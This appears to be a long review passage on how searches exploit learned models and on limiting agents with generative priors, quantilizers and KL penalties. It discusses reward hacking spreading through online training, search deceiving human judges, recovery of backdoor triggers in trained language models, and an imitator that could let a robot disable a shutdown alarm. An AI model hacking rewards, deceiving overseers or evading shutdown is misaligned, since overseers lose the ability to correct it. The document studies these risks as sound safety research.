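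| GPT-4o, given corpus examples and a description | 0.45 | 75 |

EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of features, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.5% to 69.6%, so the improvement is modest. All three versions of EPO beat the corpus examples on roughly 95% or more of features. Some of their prompts also helped correct one feature's misleading label. The corpus examples suggested that the feature responded to recent celebrities, but references to famous people of the past activated it more strongly.

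However, the permitted range is wide. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, far above the limit of 6 that Thompson and colleagues used for ordinary text, although the limits depend on different models and aren't directly comparable. Activations several times the corpus maximum also suggest that many of these prompts are unusual in ways that cross-entropy doesn't measure.

In another 500 tasks, the goal was to change one sentence of a story so that a different word became the likely continuation. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the edit had to make economists find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced a nonsensical sentence that mentioned shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense. EPO inserted the target word itself in eight of 20 sampled stories, and EPO-Assist did so in two. GPT-4o did best on these tasks, but it had been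 told which word to aim for.

The remaining ten tasks use models that Graham and colleagues or others had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a two- or three-token password. The score doesn't improve when only half a password is right, so no single swap looks promising, and a fluency term can't help with that.

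Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) designed *ADAPT* to keep the search from getting stuck. It first grows many short prompts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. It then improves the best prompts by swapping tokens, choosing some replacements using gradients and others from the model's predictions. It keeps separate groups of prompts so that variants of one early success can't displace all the others. They report that ADAPT consistently outperformed GCG, EPO and a gradient-free search across layers and feature types in Gemma 2 2B.

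ADAPT can also apply the fluency penalty only when a prompt's cross-entropy is above a chosen threshold. Below that threshold, making the prompt more predictable no longer improves the objective, which should discourage repetitive text.

### When the language model becomes a second target

A researcher who had worked on adversarial training described a more serious failure in a comment on an online forum. The work used a classifier that scored text for descriptions of injury, and a language model that was meant to keep the adversarial text realistic. With a fairly small language model, such as GPT-Neo, and a badly chosen threshold, the search often returned a string of seemingly random words. The language model rated the string as fairly probable, and the classifier gave it a low injury score. Both scores were wrong. The comment gives no figures, but we should expect this failure from the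 objective.

Let p be the true probability of a text and p̂ the language model's estimate, and write the model's error as δ = log p̂ − log p. The search then maximises

βf + log p + δ.

The error δ acts as a second score alongside f. The search benefits from finding nonsense that the language model overrates just as it does from a real rise in f. It benefited from the curved generator's errors in a similar way in the worked example. Training doesn't reliably remove the language model's errors, because it measures the model's predictions only on real text. In EPO, the gradient that proposes swaps includes the fluency term, so it can lead the search directly towards text that the language model overrates.

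A threshold leaves plenty of room for this. Since probabilities sum to one, at most e^(nc) texts of n tokens can have a cross-entropy of c or less per token. For 12 tokens and a limit of 6, that is about 2 × 10³¹ texts. If the language model gives just 1% of its probability to nonsense, as many as 2 × 10²⁹ nonsense strings could pass. A classifier that misjudges one in a thousand of those would leave up to 2 × 10²⁶ that fool both models. The choice of limit matters a lot, because raising it from 6 to 7 multiplies the maximum number of texts that can pass by about 160,000. A smaller model also predicts real text less well, so a threshold loose enough to admit ordinary sentences will tend to admit more nonsense too.

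Averaging over tokens weakens the test further. If eleven tokens each have a surprise (−log p) of 3 and a twelfth has a surprise of 15, the average is 4. This is close to the 3.7 of ordinary text, even though the twelfth token had a probability of about 3 in ten million.

*Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (2024) documents a small, clear case of the fluency term rewarding the wrong thing. At the start of a text, Gemma concentrated its probability on fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu", so the fluency term gave them high scores and they came to dominate the first position in the optimised prompts. The experimenters fixed this, the only error they had noticed, by placing the standard opening of a chat before every prompt.

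A better language model should leave fewer such errors for the search to find. Thompson and colleagues observed that measuring fluency with a larger model produced prompts that people found easier to understand. Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between human ratings of fluency and cross-entropy on a subset of their examples. That supports cross-entropy as a general measure, but a search tends to select text for which the two disagree. A stricter check would be to have people, or a language model not used in the search, rate the finished prompts.

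## How could a generative model constrain an agent's actions?

Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, suggests training a generative model on people's trajectories, the sequences of states and actions they produce while doing a task. The agent would then draw a new trajectory from this model, conditioned on the task going well. An agent that instead searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward may bring about a situation that scores well but looks nothing like what anyone wanted. Marks draws an analogy with image generation, where gradient ascent on a classifier's "cat" output gives a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, while a generative model conditioned on the caption "cat" gives an ordinary picture of a cat.

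The proposal assumes that choosing actions to maximise a predicted reward goes wrong in the same way as choosing pixels to maximise a class output. Recent experiments with learned world models show that this can happen.

### Plans that exploit a world model

A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Feeding each prediction back in gives a forecast for a whole sequence of actions. Gradient-based planning keeps the network frozen and changes the actions to maximise

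f(a₁, …, a_H) = −‖ẑ − z_goal‖²,

where ẑ is the forecast of the final state and z_goal is the state the agent should reach. This is activation maximisation with actions in place of pixels. Training fits the world model to recorded trajectories one step at a time, so it does little to make forecasts accurate for action sequences unlike the recorded ones.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared a world model's forecasts with what happened when a simulator executed the same actions. The model, DINO-WM, works on image features from a pretrained vision network. On 50 new problems in a simulated maze, the search steadily reduced the forecast distance to the goal but not the actual distance.

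They also tried the cross-entropy method (CEM), which uses no gradient. CEM draws many action sequences at random, keeps those with the best forecasts, fits a distribution to them, and draws the next batch from that distribution. On the maze problems, its forecasts almost matched the outcomes. The table gives success rates when the agent repeatedly carries out part of its plan and then replans.

| Task | Gradient planning | CEM | Gradient planning after adversarial training |
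|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing an object) | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 92% | 98% |
| Wall (passing between two rooms) | 80% | 82% | 96% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 42% | 66% | 76% |

For the last column, Agrawal and colleagues retrained the world model. At each recorded step, they found small changes to the state and action that greatly increased the prediction error, and trained the model to still predict the original next state. This makes the prediction vary more smoothly with the actions, so there are fewer false optima for a gradient search to get stuck in. It also trains the model to ignore some real differences between actions, which may be why planning got worse when the changes were too large.

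A more obvious remedy was to run the planner's own action sequences in the simulator and add the results to the training data. This raised success in PointMaze to 88% but made no difference on PushT or Wall, which suggests missing data was not the main cause in those two tasks.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that a sampling search such as CEM can exploit a world model, as gradient searches do, if it runs for long enough. On Wall, they executed CEM's current plan after every round of its search, without letting the agent replan. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the forecast outcomes kept improving. The plan from round 30 failed on 64 of the 122 problems that a plan from at least one round had solved.

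Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Depending on the combination, the final plan failed on 0% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The figure was 0% when CEM planned with DINO-WM in PointMaze, the task on which Agrawal and colleagues had found almost no gap between DINO-WM's forecasts and the actual outcomes.

The losses on Wall came from a fault in the released training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the pictures but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss looked normal. The search then found oversized actions that exploited the discrepancy. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the final plan's success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

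One safeguard is to clip every action to the range in the training data. On Wall, this raised success only to 52%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, just 3% of the planned actions were outside that range, and clipping changed success from 64% to 61%. The remaining bad plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model mispredicted. Clipping the codes in DGN-AM had the same limitation.

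Inspecting the forecast states doesn't help much either. For nearly all the bad plans, the final forecast state was about as close to the training data as real states are. Tests that used only the forecast scored at most 0.63 at telling bad plans from good ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A prior over states alone would therefore have accepted most of these plans. Rejecting them would also require checking whether the planned actions could lead to those states.

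Tian and colleagues' own remedy is a limited check of this kind. A small network estimates the sum of the five actions between two consecutive forecast states. They penalise a plan if its actions have a different sum. The success rate rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. Where the planner had rarely lost a solution after finding it, the check brought no significant gain, and in PointMaze the success rate fell from 100% to 92%.

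### What a prior over trajectories contains

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Models in Decision Making*, break the probability of a trajectory τ into three parts:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · Π p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) · π(a_t|s_t).

The first part is the probability of the starting state s₀. The second is the dynamics, which describe how the world responds to each action. The third is the base policy π, which gives the probability of each action in a given state. Multiplying p(τ) by exp(R(τ)), where R is the total reward, gives, up to a constant factor, the distribution q* from earlier with β = 1.

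The planners above use only the dynamics. A perfect world model would stop them from exploiting false forecasts, but they could still choose actions that no person would take. In Marks's example, a planner may knock over a vase that stands on the shortest route because the reward doesn't depend on vases. If people in the training data never knock vases over, the base policy gives that action a very low probability.

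Marks expects such an agent to show fewer new behaviours of any kind, including reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend), deception and resistance to being switched off. Training on recorded behaviour also lets the agent learn about dangerous actions without trying them. He describes these as sketches of arguments and proposes experiments to test them.

He also lists weaknesses. The model may produce new behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and harmful behaviour may differ only slightly from ordinary behaviour. Generative modelling also does not rule out that the network has learned goals of its own. Commenters on his post added that if an agent drifts into a state people avoid, such as standing too close to the vase, the data contain no examples of how to continue.

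### Conditioning on success

The Decision Transformer is one way to draw trajectories conditional on reward. It is a transformer, the type of network used for language models, and it learns to continue sequences of the form

g₁, o₁, a₁, g₂, o₂, a₂, …

Here o_t is an observation, a_t is an action, and g_t is the total reward from that point to the end of the episode. In use, it works like this:

1. Set g₁ to the desired total reward.
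2. Have the model choose an action that fits the sequence so far.
3. Take the action, then record its reward r_t and the next observation.
4. Set g_{t+1} = g_t − r_t and go back to step 2.

The model imitates recorded episodes that earned the requested reward, without searching over actions. Marks notes that the original Decision Transformer outperformed every recorded episode on some tasks when its developers requested a higher reward than any in the data. But no recorded episode earned such a reward, so there is less reason to expect the agent to behave like the people in the data.

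Marks describes three ways to set the condition. In the first, the designers request a fixed reward that they would be happy with. In the second, they request a reward in, say, the top 5% of those seen so far, which makes the agent a quantilizer, meaning that it draws from the best fraction of ordinary behaviour. The third is to multiply each trajectory's probability by exp(reward), as q* does. A Decision Transformer can do this by drawing a reward with probability proportional to p(R)exp(R), then generating a trajectory for that reward.

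The choice matters a lot when rare behaviour earns an extreme reward. Suppose players use a bug to score 20 points in 1 of every 10,000 recorded games, and never score more than 10 in the others. The table shows how often a perfect model of the recorded games would use the bug.

| Condition | Share of games that use the bug |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10 points | None |
| A reward in the top 5% | 1 in 500 |
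| Probability multiplied by exp(reward) | At least 69% |

Marks prefers the second method. The third makes him more nervous because it can favour a highly rewarded action even when people almost never take it.

Conditioning on reward can also lead a model to copy bad decisions that happened to turn out well. Suppose people take a guaranteed 5 points half the time. The other half, they take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10 points and nothing otherwise. Every recorded episode worth 10 points includes the gamble, so a model conditioned on 10 points always gambles. It earns 1 point on average instead of the guaranteed 5.

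With exponential weighting, the agent does almost the same here, gambling about 94% of the time. The weighting applies to how the world responds as well as to what the agent does, so the agent acts as if a favourable outcome were more likely than it is. A commenter on Marks's post pointed out this optimism bias.

### Training on the agent's own behaviour

An agent that imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. Marks therefore considers the online Decision Transformer, which first learns from recorded data, then acts and adds its own episodes to the training set. Over time it imitates a mixture of people and its own past behaviour. His main caveat is that, after enough of this training, breaking vases or hacking the reward could become both normal and highly rewarded in the data.

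Marks expects such changes to be slow enough for people to intervene. In his example, an agent aims for the top 5% of its last 10,000 episodes, one of which contains a reward hack found by chance. The top 5% is 500 episodes, so a model that always hacked would predict the other 499 badly. Training should therefore make the hack only slightly more likely. A commenter objected that a capable model could learn from a single example that much higher rewards were available and change its behaviour at once.

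Even if Marks is right about this step, the hack can spread quickly. Suppose the model copies the top 5% exactly, the hack always earns the highest reward, and each batch of 10,000 new episodes replaces the previous one. If the hack appears in 0.2% of the first new batch, all 20 of those episodes enter the top 500. The hack then appears in 4% of the second batch, 80% of the third and 100% of the fourth.

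Marks suggests that human episodes could always make up a fixed share of the training data, such as half. In this calculation, the hack then grows tenfold per batch instead of twentyfold, going from 0.2% to 2%, 20% and then 100% in the fourth batch. Preventing any growth this way would require limiting the agent's own episodes to 5% of the data. Human feedback could also stop the hack by lowering the reward for hacked episodes, but people would have to recognise it within the first few batches.

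### Denoising a whole plan

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) also starts from the observation that strong planners exploit learned models. Its method, Diffuser, uses a diffusion model to generate all the states and actions of a plan together.

Diffuser represents a plan as a table in which each column holds the state and action at one moment. It fills the table with random numbers, then removes the noise from all the columns together. Each denoising step updates a column using only that column and those near it, so the step mainly makes neighbouring moments consistent with each other. Over many steps, this can make the whole plan coherent.

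Diffuser favours plans with a high reward by using classifier guidance with a reward in place of a class. A separate network, J, learns to predict the total reward of a noisy plan, and its gradient guides each denoising step. After each step, Diffuser also resets the plan's first state to the agent's current state. Once the plan is fully denoised, the agent takes the first action and planning starts again.

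Diffuser doesn't need a reward if the task is to reach a particular place. After every denoising step, it sets the last state to the goal, and the model fills in the states in between, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a photograph. One trained model can serve many tasks because only J or the goal has to change.

Diffuser can also join pieces of its training paths into new plans. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones. Janner and colleagues present this as an advantage, but it also loosens the constraint on the agent. If each part of a harmful plan appears somewhere in the data, a prior that mainly measures how well neighbouring steps fit together may allow the whole plan.

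Strong guidance could also make the planned states inconsistent with the planned actions. Diffuser generates both, so guidance can raise a state-based reward by producing states that the actions would never lead to. Shao and colleagues list physically implausible transitions among the main risks of generative world models. Replanning after every action limits the effect of such mismatches, because each new plan starts from the state the agent has actually reached.

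### Searching the noise of a frozen policy

The closest match to searching an image generator's codes is DSRL, a robotics method introduced in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a diffusion policy, which is a diffusion model that copies human demonstrations. A deterministic sampler turns the current state s and some random noise w into an action a = G(s, w). DSRL keeps this policy frozen and trains a much smaller one to choose w.

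The reward depends on what happens in the world after the action, so nobody can backpropagate through all of it. DSRL instead learns to estimate future reward:

1. Take an action and record the state, action, reward and next state.
2. Train a network Q_A(s, a) to estimate the total future reward after action a.
3. Draw random noise w, convert it to an action with the frozen policy, and train a second network Q_W(s, w) to match Q_A's estimate for that action.
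4. Train the small policy to choose the w with the highest Q_W.

Different values of w often give nearly the same action, and step 3 lets one trial of that action improve the estimates for all of them. In one simulated task, a simpler version of DSRL that learns directly from w needed about twice as many trials. Wagenmaker and colleagues used the simpler version on real robots.

| Task | Frozen policy alone | With chosen noise | Training episodes |
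|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | About 40 |
| Turn on a toaster | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 |
| Put a spoon on a plate | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 |

The policy for the cube task had learned from ten demonstrations. A standard reinforcement-learning method given the same demonstrations never succeeded. The other two tasks used π₀, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3 billion parameters.

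DSRL can also learn from recorded data alone. In tests on ten simulated tasks, it raised the success rate from 0% to 88% on one task, but the rate stayed at 0% on two others. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen policy determines what the method can explore, and that some policies may not be steerable. Some limitation of this kind is unavoidable if the frozen policy is to constrain the agent.

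They argue that the small policy can search the noise without restriction because the frozen policy turns any noise into an action like those in its training data. This is too strong as a general claim, because the frozen policy learned from ordinary noise and, as we saw earlier, extreme noise can produce outputs far from the data. Q_W also learns only from ordinary noise, so its estimates for extreme values may be wrong in ways that the search can exploit. Keeping the noise w within the range of typical random draws would reduce both risks.

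Typical actions can add up to an unusual trajectory. DSRL's prior covers one action or one short block of actions at a time, and the reward may favour the same rare choice at every step. If people choose an option one time in ten, independently each time, the probability that they choose it 20 times in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. Diffuser's prior covers a whole plan, so it can in principle assign such a sequence a low probability.

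*Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) reports that weakly constrained noise search suffers from mode collapse, in which the agent uses only a few of its available behaviours. DGN-AM had a similar problem, producing one composition per class. The new method learns to adjust the original random noise instead of replacing it, and the adjustment depends on both the state and that noise. In tests on manipulation and locomotion, it kept more of the frozen policy's variety and improved success.

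### Showing people hypothetical behaviour

A generative model can also help people find errors in a reward before an agent acts on it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST for training a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would rate an agent's behaviour. ReQueST makes up trajectories and asks the person to rate them, so the agent doesn't have to carry them out. Each trajectory maximises

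J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful a rating would be and λ is the weight of the prior. Dividing by λ gives the likelihood-term search from earlier, with J as the score and β = 1/λ.

Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. The first favours trajectories on which several reward models disagree, and the second favours trajectories unlike those already rated. The third favours a low predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour. The fourth favours a high predicted reward, which amounts to activation maximisation on the reward model. If the resulting behaviour is bad despite its high predicted reward, the person's rating corrects the reward model.

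Their trajectory distribution p(τ) includes the starting state and the dynamics but no base policy. A trajectory therefore counts as realistic if the starting state and dynamics allow it, even if no person would act that way. This is useful because people have to see bad behaviour to rate it.

The experiments covered three domains:

| Domain | Change between training and test | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
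| Handwritten digits | From 5–9 to 0–4 | Intermediate |
| Navigation on a flat map | Agent starts in the opposite corner | 0 |
| Car-racing video game | None | ∞ |

At λ = 0, the states in a trajectory don't have to follow from one another. In the digit and racing domains, a variational autoencoder's decoder still produces each state, so part of the prior still applies. Reddy and colleagues use λ = ∞ to mean that the dynamics model supplies every state after the first, so the search can't choose those states directly.

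In the navigation task, the agent has to reach a goal and avoid a trap. During training it starts near the goal, so it rarely comes near the trap. ReQueST could query any position on the map, and its reward model learned to detect every unsafe state. In the test, its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods could query only visited states. Their reward models detected no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

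ReQueST also corrected a reward hack in this task. The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted high reward for going further in that direction. Searching for high predicted reward therefore produced positions in the far corner. Neutral ratings for those positions corrected the error.

Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task so that λ = 0 would work best and λ = ∞ would fail. They also wrote its dynamics by hand, so the task shows how a strong prior can hide an important danger but doesn't test a learned prior. On the digit and navigation tasks, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, or did worse, when the test conditions matched those in training.

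In car racing, trajectories optimised with the likelihood term were incomprehensible even at high λ, so Reddy and colleagues had to constrain them much more tightly. They started each trajectory from a real recorded state and limited how later states could follow from it. After training, the agent plans by gradient ascent through the dynamics model without the likelihood term, so it could still exploit errors in the model's forecasts.

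All the ratings came from computer programs standing in for people. In navigation and racing, these programs used the true reward, so they could rate a bizarre state as easily as an ordinary one. A person might not know how to rate a bizarre state, so the best λ for human raters could be higher than the best values in these experiments.

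## Does staying close to typical behaviour keep an agent safe?

An agent that stays near ordinary human behaviour can still do harm if its model of that behaviour is wrong, or if the reward favours the harmful things people rarely do. It may also be unable to do anything that people haven't done before. AI safety researchers raised versions of these worries before generative models could produce convincing pictures.

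### A conservative concept of a screwdriver

In the 2016 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to train a system to form "conservative concepts", which exclude highly atypical examples. Suppose a system receives detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make screwdrivers. We would like fairly average ones, but extremely tiny ones may be cheaper to make.

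The simplest rule that separates the two sets of scans may also accept tiny screwdrivers. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the data. The system can't copy any of those to the precision of the scan, so it can't make a screwdriver that this rule accepts. A conservative concept lies somewhere between these two rules, and Taylor and colleagues say it isn't yet clear what counts as a reasonable one.

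If an agent makes whatever a classifier most confidently labels "screwdriver", it produces adversarial inputs. Generative models seem to offer a way to avoid this, but Taylor and colleagues had doubts about two ways of using them.

One way is to train a GAN, so that the system learns to make objects its discriminator can't tell from real screwdrivers. But the system may be much better at telling objects apart than at making them. If the system doesn't have the exact shades of paint used on the training examples, the discriminator can reject everything it makes on colour alone. If the discriminator rejects normal and tiny screwdrivers with equal confidence, training won't favour the normal ones.

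The other way is to compress each screwdriver to its important features and generate new objects that match the examples only in those features. If an autoencoder is used for this, it may have adversarial inputs, strange objects that it treats as matching the examples. The same thing happened later with text, when a search found nonsense that a small language model rated as probable. Taylor and colleagues suggest that good anomaly detection might help, but an anomaly detector is another learned model that the search could exploit.

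### The most face-like face

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. Participants in an online discussion summarised one of these points as the idea that machine learning has learned what human faces look like more easily than some people expected, so it may learn human values too. A critic had replied that asking such a system for the most face-like thing possible doesn't produce a face. The participants disagreed about whether this was a fair test.

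One of them pointed out that nobody generates faces by maximising a classifier's "face" output. The nearest equivalent in a generator is to use its most probable code. For StyleGAN2, that code is all zeros, and it produces a normal face.

Another replied that an agent needs the highest-scoring output, which is not the most probable one. Someone who wants an excellent essay has no use for the most probable one, which is a single word or, if we correct for length, the same word repeated over and over.

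The defender of generative models answered that you get a good essay by sampling realistic essays conditional on quality. A classifier alone doesn't contain enough information to write one. A planner could combine a generative model of possible futures with a learned model that rates how good they are, much as guided diffusion combines an image model with a classifier. The critic accepted that the prior keeps guided images realistic.

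They still disagreed about the drawbacks of this. The critic argued that the prior trades quality for typicality, which does little harm with faces because good pictures of faces are typical of the training data. But most good futures would look strange to us now, the critic said, and a planner that has to stay near past plans can't bring them about. The critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would rarely or never produce good faces under classifier guidance.

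Nobody in the exchange tested this prediction, and the image experiments described earlier give mixed evidence. BigGAN could draw scenes from outside its training classes, but PPGN did badly on people and giraffes. A generator can therefore combine familiar elements in new ways, but it may fail when the elements are missing from its training data.

The defender's best reply was that a planning model can gradually learn to do new things by retraining on its own plans, and that people also plan for unfamiliar futures without much difficulty. Retraining would make the agent more capable, but it would also change what counts as typical. This is how the reward hack in the earlier calculation spread to every episode.

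The critic's further argument applies even if human judges replace the learned score, because people can mistake a bad outcome for a good one. If an AI system's task is so difficult that deceiving the judges is easier, the search may find the deception first. A prior over human plans helps only to the extent that people rarely deceive their judges in comparable situations.

### Drawing from the top fraction

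One way to limit optimisation is to have an agent accept any plan that is good enough, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the agent could still choose an extreme plan. An agent told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability might first consider making as many as physically possible. That plan meets the requirement, so the agent could stop looking and carry it out.

Marks preferred a quantilizer, which ranks the actions of a base policy by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The announcement gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

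Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards the lower-scoring actions and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to one. This rescaling multiplies a probability by at most 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If C(a) is a cost that is never negative, multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding over all actions gives

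E_Q[C] ≤ E_D[C]/q.

Suppose people acting normally cause a disaster in 1 of every 10,000 decisions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster in at most 1% of its decisions, and it reaches that limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1% by score. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous.

A quantilizer does need a safe base policy. Taylor and colleagues call this the main difficulty, because a random action from the base policy has to be safe while a random action from its top 1% still has to solve the task. For very hard tasks these requirements conflict, which is the critic's point about unusual plans. If only one plan in a billion would work, q has to be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to choose such plans often. The limit on disasters is then useless for any disaster that the base policy causes more often than about one time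 in a billion.

The base policy is also usually a learned model. If the disaster rate under that model is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the limit at q = 0.01 rises from 1% to 10%. Even when the risk of each decision is limited, the total risk grows with the number of decisions. If each decision carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 decisions is 63%.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what the guarantee assumes about costs. Carey writes an action's true performance as U + I, where U is the reward the designer wrote down and I is everything the designer left out. The demonstrations only have to be adequate on average, meaning that I averages at least −k under D, for some known k.

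If I can't exceed a limit c, the quantilizer's average performance is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

The last term matters because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms. Suppose the top 10% of demonstrated actions each have a hidden harm of 90, while the other 90% each have a hidden benefit of 10. The average of I is then zero, so the demonstrations look fine. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only from the harmful group and causes a harm of 90 every time. The formula also gives 90 when k = 0 and c = 10.

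If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the possible loss has none either, and only plain imitation has a guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but benefits are not, either full optimisation or imitation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. Quantilizing has the best guarantee only when hidden benefits are limited and hidden harms are not.

Carey also shows that maximising a weighted sum of reward and closeness to the demonstrations can lead to unlimited losses when actions are continuous. The likelihood-term search maximises a sum of this form and always returns a single best action. If the hidden loss is concentrated on that action, the average loss over the demonstrations barely changes. Drawing at random avoids this by spreading the choice over many actions.

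Carey then compared quantilizers with imitation and with reinforcement learning in three games, each with a flawed reward.

| Game | Flawed reward | True performance | Demonstrations | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
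| Video Pinball | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

In all three games, the reinforcement-learning agent scored highly on the flawed reward but performed badly. In Hopper, it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than this agent in every game, but they did better than simply copying people in only one. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Pinball, because the hidden part of the reward was never positive there.

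One reason may be a lack of training data, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games. Carey also notes that the theory assumes direct access to the base policy, but the experiments used only samples from it.

### What a limit on KL divergence allows

Training a language model on a learned reward usually involves a KL penalty instead of a quantilizer. The penalty limits the total departure from the base model but doesn't limit how much more likely any one output can become. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or about 4.6, from its base policy. If a disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance under the base policy, the quantilizer can raise that chance to at most 1%, but another policy with the same KL divergence could raise it to 57%.

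This can lead to over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising after the true value has started to fall. Suppose the true values of ordinary outputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the learned reward gives each of these outputs a score equal to its true value. One output in 10,000 is a hack with a true value of −10 and a score of 6. The table shows the result of sampling from q*, the best policy for each optimisation strength β.

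| β | KL divergence | Average score | Average true value | Share of hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.74 | 2.4% |
| 1.5 | 2.30 | 2.44 | −0.90 | 21% |
| 2 | 6.34 | 4.75 | −6.25 | 69% |
| 6 | 9.21 | 6.00 | −10.00 | Over 99.9% |
| 12 | 72 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0.01% |

The true value peaks near β = 1, but the score keeps rising all the way down the table, so someone who watched only the score would miss the fall in true value.

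The recovery in the last row illustrates a theorem from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which treats a learned reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare at least exponentially fast, loosening the KL penalty enough lets the best policy reach an arbitrarily high true value. In the example, excellent outputs eventually outscore the hack.

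This recovery may not happen in practice, because it depends on outputs twelve standard deviations better than average, and a real base model may have none. If no output had a true value above 5, the hack would keep the highest score and dominate at every large β. Light tails therefore don't guarantee a good result when the true value has an upper limit.

Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values become rare more slowly, are worse. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

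A short calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the error is unrelated to the true value and exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The average error is then 1.5. Now consider a policy that acts like the base model 999 times in 1,000. The other time, it draws from the base model's outputs with errors above one million. Those outputs make up only 1 in 10¹⁸ of the total, but the policy uses them so seldom that the KL divergence is at most

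0.001 × log(10¹⁸) ≈ 0.04.

The average error rises from 1.5 to about 1,500, which makes the learned reward much higher. The true value doesn't improve, because the new outputs are no better than ordinary ones. If the errors came from a standard normal distribution, the same KL divergence could raise their average by at most 0.29. Switching to even rarer outputs, and using them less often, raises the heavy-tailed reward further while reducing the divergence.

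Whether this matters for real reward models depends on their tails. Ordinary sampling can't measure these tails, because finding one extreme error could require 10¹⁸ texts. Kwa and colleagues therefore adapted a discrete optimisation method to measure them, and found results consistent with light-tailed errors. However, heavy-tailed distributions are common in the world, and the researchers warn that future sources of reward may have them.

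A reward model for texts of limited length has a highest possible score, so its errors can't have an infinite tail. But if that score is in the millions, a policy could still exploit the model in almost the same way.

### When the imitator doesn't know what a person would do

These results assume that the base policy is the one we want to stay close to. In practice it is a learned imitation of people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that this can make the KL limit much weaker than it looks.

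A Bayesian imitator predicts what a person will do by averaging the predictions of many hypotheses about their behaviour, weighting each by how well it has predicted the person so far. In a new situation, hypotheses that made the same predictions in the past may make different ones. The imitator then gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because their past behaviour doesn't rule those actions out.

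Suppose a robot hears an alarm for the first time, and two hypotheses remain about what its operator would do.

| Action | Hypothesis A (weight 95%) | Hypothesis B (weight 5%) | Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 90% | 30% | 87% | 30% |
| Carry on | 10% | 20% | 10.5% | 10% |
| Disable the alarm | 0% | 50% | 2.5% | 0% |

If hypothesis A is correct, the operator would never disable the alarm, so a KL limit relative to the operator would rule this action out. But always disabling the alarm gives a KL divergence of only log(1/0.025), or about 3.7, relative to the Bayesian imitator.

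The problem gets worse over long sequences. If a hypothesis starts with weight w, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. An agent can therefore follow that hypothesis for any number of steps, and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be at most log(1/w), which is about 3.0 for w = 0.05.

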